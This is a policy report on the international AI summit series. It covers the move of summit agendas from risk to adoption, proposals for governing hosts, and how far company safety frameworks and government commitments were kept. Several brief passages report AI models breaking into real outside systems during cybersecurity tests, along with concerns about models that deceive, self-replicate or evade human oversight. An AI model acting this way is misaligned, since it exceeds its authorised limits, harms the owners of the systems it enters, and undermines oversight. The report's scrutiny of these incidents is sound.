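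The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host the 2028 summit. It also described itself as co-host of the 2027 Geneva summit, in a statement carried by the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi. Parmelin called the country a partner for 2027, and the Swiss did not name a co-host in their August announcements. As recently as May 2026, Swiss officials told campaigners only that the Emirates and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting later summits. The Emirates is therefore the likely host for 2028, though the Swiss have been more guarded about it than the Emiratis. If it does host, the series will move from Geneva to the region that Swiss officials had named as a competitor for Geneva's role.

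### Invited, but with what influence?

Campaign groups have attended every summit, and now complain mostly about what happens beforehand. In May 2026 the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and rights groups, and a research centre at National Law University Delhi held an online workshop with more than 65 people from five regions. BAKOM co-hosted it. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that every regional group wanted human rights at the centre of the summit, and that the most consistent practical request was for money. Organisations that see AI's effects at first hand often can't afford to attend in Geneva, and some of their staff can't get visas.

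Participants also asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and a public account of how their contributions affected it. A host can easily ask for ideas, but it is hard to verify whether they influenced the agenda. Velasco and colleagues make a related point about committees that include outsiders as token members.

BAKOM replied that the format was still open and that it wanted people and companies from developing countries to be heard. The published account mentions no promise of travel money or a formal role. The previous December's draft budget allotted 30,000 francs for the expenses of important outside speakers and another 30,000 for visa coordination and invitation letters. Even if the first sum were spent entirely on campaigners from distant countries, it would pay for perhaps ten or fifteen of them to attend.

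The organisers did consult. By the end of 2025 they had received more than 80 suggestions for topics from federal offices and outsiders. A further exercise by the foundation ICT4Peace and the group GenAI Zürich drew 55 written submissions, and two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate its roundtable (Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*). But ICT4Peace (2026) summarises the themes without attributing any of them, under the usual confidentiality rule for such meetings. This lets people speak more freely, and also prevents contributors from tracing what became of their proposals.

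The August priorities are an early test. Human rights had topped the list in all five regional groups, but neither priority mentions them, though "trustworthy" and "responsible" could cover them. The detailed programme was still to come, so the campaigners may still get more than the priorities suggest.

### Should hosts have less freedom?

In a memo from Oxford, Velasco and colleagues proposed moving some of these instruments from the host to a small permanent team, which would work alongside each host's staff from one summit to the next. This would have helped hosts that, unlike Britain, have few officials with experience of advanced AI.

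The meeting would split into two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of leading AI countries would deal with the governance of the most advanced AI, with the main companies as observers. In Track 2, a wider set of guests would discuss AI in the public interest, and the host would choose the agenda. A committee of the core countries would keep a multi-year plan for Track 1, and three successive hosts would coordinate their work under it. The right to bid to host would rotate between regions, and the core group would choose the winner two years ahead.

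The advantage is that hosts could no longer change the main subject to suit their own interests. A new host could add topics in Track 2 but couldn't drop severe risks. Governments and companies would also know that they would be asked about last year's promises. Such follow-up is difficult when the officials who took the notes have gone back to other jobs.

The memo acknowledges the case for leaving hosts free to shape their summits. Leaders put their time and reputation into these events because they have that freedom, and their commitment gives the negotiators leverage. A government asked to pay for a summit with someone else's agenda might well decline. Guests might also stay away if formal rules made them feel bound.

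The memo would let only members of the core group bid to host. Its list of sixteen likely members leaves out Switzerland, even though the memo recommends neutral venues. The list also includes no country in Africa or Latin America, so the rotation between regions could not reach either one. The criteria would have to be loosened before Geneva, Nairobi or Brasília could host.

The core group would also include the United States, which has since told the other governments that it rejects global governance of AI. A standing committee on that subject would either go ahead without the United States or give it a say over the agenda every year. Under the present system, a host can put severe risks on the programme without asking anyone, and the United States can decide whether to come. For people concerned about severe risks, a host who shares their concern and can set the agenda alone may be more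 useful than a committee that has to agree, though only one host so far has put those risks first.

Some of the reform is already happening without rules. The Swiss officials describe a troika of hosts that already works informally. BAKOM told the May workshop that it was thinking about how to institutionalise the series without duplicating the UN's Global Dialogue. The Emirates announced its turn to host two years in advance, which is the notice Velasco and colleagues wanted, and there was no formal bid or vote.

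## Why did the agenda move from risk to adoption?

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which more than three times as many countries have endorsed, does not contain the word "risk". The agenda began to widen in Seoul, nearly six months before the American election, so the Trump administration, whose vice president later mocked AI safety in Paris, did not start the shift.

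### What changed in the wording

The table counts words in the body of each text, excluding headings, titles and lists of signatories. Compounds such as "risk-based" count, but "safeguard" and "social safety nets" do not. "Adopt" counts only where it means taking up AI. The copies come from the UK government, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Prime Minister of Canada and the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

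| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| safe, safety | 15 | 12 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| frontier | 8 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| adopt, adoption | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

The ministers' statement is the longest of the five, which inflates its numbers a little. Length can't explain the zeros, because the New Delhi text is longer than the Seoul leaders' declaration. The steep fall came between May 2024 and February 2025.

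The harms discussed at the summits changed first. The Bletchley signatories were worried about misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The Seoul ministers described in more detail models that help terrorists with chemical or biological weapons, and models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The only risk in the Paris statement is to "information integrity", though its signatories also wanted to reduce inequality, market concentration and AI's environmental costs. In New Delhi, the closest thing to a harm was AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources.

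The systems under discussion changed too. Bletchley was mainly about "highly capable general-purpose AI models", which a handful of companies build. The Paris statement covers AI in general and favours open models, which developers publish for others to use and adapt. The New Delhi text is mostly about applications and "use cases", which almost any country could have.

Governments promised less at later summits. At Bletchley they agreed to develop risk-based policies and support an international research network on frontier AI safety, and at Seoul ministers planned to work on testing guidelines and risk thresholds. The Paris signatories mostly reported things already under way, such as a platform for public interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. On safety, they promised only to keep working on information integrity and transparency. In New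 Delhi, governments mostly took note of voluntary platforms.

The summits covered AI's benefits from the start, and this part of the agenda changed least. The first two of the Bletchley declaration's ten paragraphs are largely about benefits, including health, food security and clean energy, and a later one covers the needs of developing countries. The Seoul ministers gave seven numbered paragraphs to innovation and inclusivity and six to safety. At New Delhi, six of the seven pillars were about spreading AI, using it or running it efficiently. The main thing to explain is therefore why risks dropped off the agenda.

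### Which explanations fit the dates?

The hosts' industrial interests predate the summits, and the text from each summit after Britain's suits its host. The Seoul ministers encouraged the use of "low-power AI chips", and South Korea is one of the world's main chipmakers. The preference for open models in Paris suited Mistral, a French developer that had built its reputation on them. India has a vast number of potential users and few frontier developers, so cheap, widely shared applications suited it well. This does not prove that companies wrote the texts. Britain is home to Google DeepMind but still chose to talk about risk, so industrial interest explains the direction the summits took after Britain better than it explains where they started.

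Doubts about a narrow focus on catastrophe are just as old. The Bletchley signatories listed fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content alongside frontier risks, and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". Six months later the leaders in Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* described this consensus as the summit's biggest achievement.

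Critics of the early focus on risk had two different complaints. Some thought it neglected the harms AI was already causing, and the Paris agenda addressed this by including jobs, energy and market power. Others thought it would lead to too much regulation. That complaint became prominent at the summits only with the new American government, and the Paris agenda did little to address it.

The agenda widened before the guest list did, so new guests can't have started the shift. The same number of non-EU countries endorsed the Bletchley text and the Seoul ministers' statement, and most of the growth in the group came later, in New Delhi. The broader agenda more likely attracted guests, who then gave hosts a reason to keep it. It is also unclear whether the newcomers wanted risk taken off the agenda, since the African Union's own AI strategy includes reducing AI's risks.

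Competition for investment also came late. Hosts and companies had nothing like the Paris pledges to announce at Bletchley or in Seoul, and France had chosen its themes months before those pledges. Ministers seeking investment have an obvious reason to keep catastrophic risk off the programme, so the money probably helped to fix the new agenda in place. India's IT minister put the infrastructure commitments at more than 250 billion dollars, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration*, while a Fortune headline put them at 200 billion. The same competition affects the next host, Switzerland, which wants to position itself as a "dynamic research and innovation hub", according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025).

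### Vance in Paris

"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance told the summit on 11 February 2025, according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He said AI safety had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago", and that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity". *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, credited him with having "reset the global dialogue".

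The dates don't support the claim that France changed the agenda for Trump. In May 2024, the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit". *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, the co-chairs of the working group on AI governance, says the group had met for seven months by the time of the Paris summit, so it must have begun around July 2024. Trump won the election that November and took office three weeks before the summit. If France had rewritten its agenda for him, it would presumably have removed the words on inclusivity and diversity that reportedly kept the United States from signing the summit's declaration.

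Vance and his host, President Macron, largely agreed on the main theme. University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* lists innovation and investment among Macron's central themes and notes that Vance endorsed the emphasis on opportunity. Vance directed his criticism at regulation, above all by foreign governments that were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as an attack on European policy. The summit text already no longer mentioned severe risks by the time he spoke.

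The new US administration helps to explain the change of language at the New Delhi summit. India had called its working group "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The new heading was already in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February, before the summit opened. India probably did not dislike the word "safe", since it had chosen it for the group and endorsed both the Bletchley text and the Seoul ministers' statement. But it wanted as many signatures as possible, and the United States was the most reluctant important signatory. That reluctance is my main reason for guessing that "safe" was dropped to help secure the US signature. No published record shows who asked for the change.

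The hosts' interests and the doubts about a narrow agenda came before the shift. The guest list, the investment race and the change of government in Washington sped it up. The change in Washington was probably decisive only at the end, when the drafters went from treating safety as one topic among many to avoiding the word.

### A loss or a correction?

Velasco and colleagues defended the series as the only forum devoted to the most capable systems, and on that view the shift to adoption is a loss. Few governments can influence how companies build frontier models, and the summits were a rare place where those governments met each other and the companies' heads. Other forums already covered every other subject on the New Delhi programme, but they covered severe risks much less.

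Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the change, calling Vance's remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift" and urging governments to stop treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The Chamber represents companies that sell AI and would have to follow any rules, so its approval is weak evidence that other countries gained.

A better argument for the correction is that an agenda about adoption gives small countries that will never build a frontier model a reason to attend. Their governments can do nothing about risk thresholds in California, but they can train teachers, buy computing power and decide which AI systems their hospitals use. These countries also have a stake in the risks, because they would suffer from a pandemic or cyberattack that a frontier model made possible, but they have no influence over those risks.

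The Seoul ministers' statement suggests that one text can address both risk and adoption. Ministers from Kenya, Rwanda, Indonesia and Chile endorsed its passages on evading human oversight along with those on digital divides. Widening the agenda therefore looks like a correction, but it doesn't seem to have required dropping the risks, which looks like a loss. If India had kept them, though, the United States might not have signed, and perhaps China wouldn't have either, since it had not endorsed the Seoul statement. Someone who thinks a declaration is worthless without those two governments could reasonably prefer the New Delhi text.

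### Where safety survived

Safety remained part of the preparations. The Paris governance group, which included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, worked on safety frameworks, technical standards and ethics guidelines. The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety. In New Delhi, governments recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices. Safety researchers could use much of this material, even if it isn't labelled as safety work. Bengio also presented the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi.

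The most sensitive discussions had always taken place in a smaller group. At Bletchley, only ten countries, the EU and ten companies joined the session recorded in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The G7, whose members were all in that session, returned to the subject at Evian in June 2026. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the leaders promised closer coordination on the risks of advanced AI and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability.

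They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models. Anthropic's Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in software, had made this urgent. A government without access to such a model can't use it to find the flaws in its own systems before an attacker does, so safety and adoption are both reasons to ask for access.

### What governments have asked for since July 2026

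The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (UN News, in Global Issues, 2026) framed it around whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm, wording close to Bletchley's. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke at the Dialogue about his country's plans for the 2027 summit. According to La Télé, he wanted to emphasise the participation of developing countries and better connect rules, science and practical uses.

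Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

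The effect on governments was quick. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, leaders and ministers pointed to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". They came from 21 countries and the European Commission, and included Friedrich Merz of Germany and Mark Carney of Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, sets out their demands:

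- Companies should have to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess them.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should consider a new body to set standards, check compliance and call states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore and the EU all support this call, and all had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration seven months earlier. Going from taking note of voluntary platforms to demanding mandatory tests is a large change, and the leaders gave the incidents as a reason. But the United States, China, India, Japan and Britain, which had made the New Delhi text so mild, did not sign, and a smaller group can agree on a stricter text more easily. The incidents and the absence of these governments probably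 both contributed to the change.

Company heads asked for some of the same things two days later at a high-level Security Council meeting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with ways for states to verify what frontier models can do.

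In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three campaigning organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of making better AI systems. The leaders' three demands do not include such a limit, though thresholds that trigger a meeting of states could become a step towards one.

By November, the language of risk and adoption had merged. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada also published as the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Its signatories call both the opportunities and the risks of frontier models "inherently global". At Bletchley, the similar phrase "inherently international" had applied only to the risks.

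All this has changed what many governments ask of AI companies and the UN, but has had much less visible effect on what they ask of the Geneva summit. The September demands were addressed to companies, governments and UN members. Britain plans to use its G20 presidency to broker the global agreement on AI that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants.

The Swiss Federal Council set Geneva's priorities on 12 August, after the first of Anthropic's disclosures but well before the leaders' call in September. The priorities bring back the word "safe", which the New Delhi Declaration did not, but they apply it to the use of AI, whereas the leaders' call is about testing models before anyone can use them. The framework BAKOM describes leaves Swiss officials room to go further, and in February the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the results of all four earlier summits (Schneider,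 in *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

Incident reporting would be the easiest item to add. The leaders, Altman and Bengio all asked for it in the same week, and Bengio also wanted a common definition of an incident. The leaders in Seoul, including the American president, had already listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" as a possible joint step in 2024. Switzerland writes the first draft, so it could include this without asking anyone. The current American government might object to a shared international system, though a voluntary one would be hard to describe as global governance.

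## Were the promises made at the summits kept?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published the safety framework they promised. Governments' most specific promise was to propose shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but none have appeared. The EU and California have since made safety frameworks part of their law, although what regulators can enforce depends a good deal on what each company chose to write in its framework.

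### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit nine months later. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight commitments. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models before release and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. It would describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below those thresholds, and what it would do if a model crossed one. If no safeguard was good enough, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other commitments cover staff and money, public reporting, and the role of outsiders in judging the risks.

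A paragraph before the numbered Seoul commitments lists eight "current best practices", such as attacking one's own models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming), guarding unreleased model weights and labelling AI-generated images. The White House had been asking AI companies to promise the same eight practices, in the same order, since July 2023. Nine of the sixteen signatories had already made those promises to the White House, so only the framework and the thresholds were new for them.

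The commitments also allow the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future". This covers all eight numbered commitments, including the one about not deploying a model. A company that changes its approach must announce the change and give its reasons, but if the text is read literally, it can drop its promise to stop and still comply.

### Who published, and when

The deadline was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies and announced the results nine days later. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had missed some part of the promise. Six got an F, and the best grade was a B- for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarizes Midas's tracker as showing that six companies met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short.

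The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the addition of four companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA, to the original sixteen signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. Magic and NVIDIA published frameworks, but the two Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, did not.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve published frameworks in March 2025. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) still counted twelve in December 2025, and found that eight signatories had broken the promise: 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.

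The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework. The latest checks on the other six are a few months older. No one has shown that any signatory has published its first framework since March 2025.

Some of the eight could argue that they had no need to write a framework, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and they build none. This may be reasonable for Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the Seoul summit. But Cohere and Naver, which are not at the frontier either, published frameworks anyway, and a company with no frontier models had little reason to sign except publicity. The argument is weakest for Mistral and Zhipu, which build some of the strongest models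 in Europe and China.

All three Chinese signatories are among the eight. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, did sign safety commitments at home under a state-backed industry alliance in December 2024, pledging to assess models before release. But only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of such assessments, according to a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for transparency but described its habit of deferring to government guidance as "complete passivity" about the most severe risks.

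### Would the frameworks exist without Seoul?

Three of the twelve frameworks are older than the commitments. Anthropic piloted the first in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. DeepMind may well have chosen the date, and perhaps hurried the work, with the summit in mind. These three companies build many of the most capable models, so the Seoul commitments had the least influence on the most important frameworks.

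The summit is much more likely to have prompted the other nine. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the twelve in 2025. Since METR's list was complete by March, at least seven companies must have published in the first three months of 2025, close to the deadline. No law explains the timing, because the EU's rules for the most capable models did not apply until August and California had not yet passed its own. A few companies might have copied their rivals without any deadline, but then some of the eight that had not published should have followed later, and none seems to have.

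So the Seoul summit probably produced up to nine documents that would otherwise have come later or not at all, though this doesn't show how valuable they are.

### What is in the frameworks

The most detailed answer comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve against 65 criteria, adapted from the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria fall into four dimensions that count equally:

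- risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and whether it looks for new ones
- risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it accepts, and what measurements would show that a model exceeds that
- risk treatment: the safeguards, and whether the company checks that they work
- risk governance: who decides, who can object and who audits

Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the more important criteria. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it ignores, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

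| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
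| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

SaferAI's scores average 29% for the three companies that had frameworks before Seoul and 16% for the nine that came later. One would expect this gap if a deadline makes companies write a framework but doesn't make them care about it. The gap also reflects money and practice, since the early companies had time to revise their frameworks before SaferAI scored them.

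A few gaps lowered nearly every company's score. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored 10% at most. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Safeguards against losing control of a model were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk. Seven companies didn't mention internal audit.

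Companies scored low partly because Stelling and colleagues measured them against a standard that older industries took decades to reach, and that the researchers themselves call aspirational. An imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, which may be a more useful benchmark. That is three times the median of 18%, so companies could improve a great deal just by copying one another. One exception is risk analysis, where even the imaginary company scores only 39% and the methods may not exist yet.

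The study acknowledges its limits. It scored what companies wrote, so a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that writes well. It also checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. Rankings further down the table also depend on the method, since another tracker put Google DeepMind far ahead of Meta.

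### From documents to conduct

There is less evidence about what companies do. The closest thing to a test is a study of the older White House commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence of each. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, scored at least 60%.

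The White House and Seoul scores aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that companies kept their White House promises three times as well as their Seoul ones. Wang and colleagues, who scored the White House promises, gave a full point for any sufficient evidence, while SaferAI, which scored the Seoul ones, graded the depth of each passage. Six of the 16 companies in the White House study were also not Seoul signatories.

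The two studies differ on security. Among the White House commitments, companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with eleven companies at zero. In SaferAI's study, the best companies wrote more precise plans for this than for any other part of risk treatment. This is probably because a company can fairly easily copy a security standard into a framework, but is reluctant to publish proof of how it guards its own weights. Companies that scored zero may therefore have some decent security, but nobody outside them can tell how much.

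Wang and colleagues blame the design of the White House commitments, which were vague and included no way to check them. They recommend that promises specify what evidence would count, and that companies report after six months on what they changed because of the promise. The Seoul text was better on evidence. Companies promised one document by one date, so outsiders could grade them within days. It was no better on reporting, so outsiders have to work out from publication dates whether companies changed anything because of the promise.

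The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and Meta had substantially implemented their frameworks by June 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs, sixteen months after the deadline. Anthropic's status is based on its own survey answers, and the Institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so the two have reasons to bias the findings in opposite directions.

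Anthropic and xAI applied their frameworks differently. In May 2025, shortly before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities. It applied stricter protections as a precaution, as its policy required. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share, and the model's scores on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

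### The promise to stop

In the strongest Seoul commitment, companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic removed its version of this pledge in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

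According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic argues that pausing is a collective action problem, because if a careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful people will produce the same models. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds put a company at a disadvantage when its rivals accept weaker safeguards. Some defenders of flexibility add that rigid rules distort risk assessment, because staff have a reason to avoid a finding that they know will halt the company.

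These are serious arguments, but the Seoul commitments were meant to answer the first. Sixteen companies made the same promise on the same day so that none would have to stop alone. This failed partly because companies then made their own frameworks depend on what their competitors do. Google DeepMind's revised framework allows it to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors have already released. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. When several companies do this, each can lower its standard a little because the others have. METR's policy director warned of a "frog-boiling effect" after Anthropic's change.

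Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. All of them said that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. Nobody has said what would trigger the pause or end it.

Anthropic gave up more than xAI or Google DeepMind did, but it probably kept to the letter of its Seoul promise. Signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they gave reasons, and Anthropic gave them at length. The smaller changes at xAI and Google DeepMind may not have met that condition. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places. DeepMind changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, replacing a reference to doubling the pace of 2020–2024 with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling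 and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes.

### The governments' promises

The companies were supposed to set their thresholds with input from their home governments. The ministers at Seoul also planned to propose shared thresholds by the Paris summit, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions thresholds. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries were still asking the UN to consider a body that would act when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds, so governments had evidently not agreed on any yet.

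The ministers who met in Seoul did not publish shared risk thresholds, partly for political reasons. France had chosen other themes for its summit, and the American government changed three weeks before it. The task is also hard, and even the companies, which know their models best, could not say how much risk they would accept. But a legislature can evidently agree on how much harm is too much. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that causes dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and note that this is consistent with the definition in California's law. Deciding which abilities in a model make that harm likely remains difficult, but the ministers could at least have published a first attempt. Because they didn't, each company chose its own thresholds.

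Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that a number of companies agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's AI safety institute test their models before release. Nothing obliged a company to hand over a particular model or to wait for the results. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. It is hard to say how complete the testing has been, because nobody publishes a list of the models that the institutes did not test.

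Later texts did not strengthen the understanding. Under the Seoul commitments, companies should consider the results of government evaluations "as appropriate". xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards in its first framework but not in its second. The September 2026 call for compulsory testing before release suggests that many governments no longer trust voluntary testing.

The United States took a different route, using export controls to block a model after its release. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards, in June 2026, and that within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. This was a far stronger step than anything in a summit text.

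The voluntary commitments companies made in New Delhi are the hardest to assess. The promise to work on under-represented languages has little to do with severe risk, and almost any amount of work would satisfy it. The leading developers were already doing some. By the standard Wang and colleagues propose, a checkable version would have named the languages, the tests and a date. Nobody seems to have graded the New Delhi commitments as the Midas Project graded the Seoul ones, and it is not obvious how anyone could.

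### From promise to law

When the Seoul commitments came out, Yoshua Bengio of the International AI Safety Report welcomed them but told Computer Weekly that formal regulation would have to back them up. He then chaired one of the expert groups that wrote the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which shows developers how to comply with the EU's AI Act. California passed SB 53 two months after the Code appeared, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025.

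| | Seoul commitments | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish by February 2025 | Adopt, and show to the EU's AI Office | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Urgent incident reports | None | Two days for the gravest, five for serious cyber breaches | 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
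| Applies from | May 2024 | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The Code's section on frameworks closely resembles the Seoul commitments, though it does not mention Seoul. Developers must define tiers of risk, say which safeguards each tier requires and justify their choices. They must also explain how outsiders, "including governments", influence the decision to go ahead, much like the eighth Seoul commitment. Some of the Code's rules are stricter than Seoul's. Developers must review their frameworks at least every twelve months, record in a changelog how and why they have changed the text, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days.

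The Seoul summit may have influenced the form of the EU's requirement that developers assess and reduce systemic risks, but it did not create the requirement. The AI Act already contained it when EU governments gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the leaders met for the summit. As CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out, the Act also told the Code's drafters to take account of "international approaches", and the Seoul text was one of those. But the form goes back to Anthropic's and METR's work in 2023, and the drafters could have taken it from there.

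Seoul seems to have influenced California's law less. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in a press release that it "codifies these voluntary commitments", but he meant the safety practices that Californian developers had designed for themselves. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite a report by experts whom the governor had convened after vetoing an earlier bill by Wiener. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as turning "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into accountability, and Seoul was only one event in those years. New York's text is nearly identical to California's, so Seoul's influence there is even less direct.

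The summit may also have made it easier to require frameworks by law. Once twelve companies had them, a legislator could ask all large developers for one without seeming unreasonable, and the companies that already had one lost little by agreeing. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported SB 53, while several industry associations opposed it or wanted it changed.

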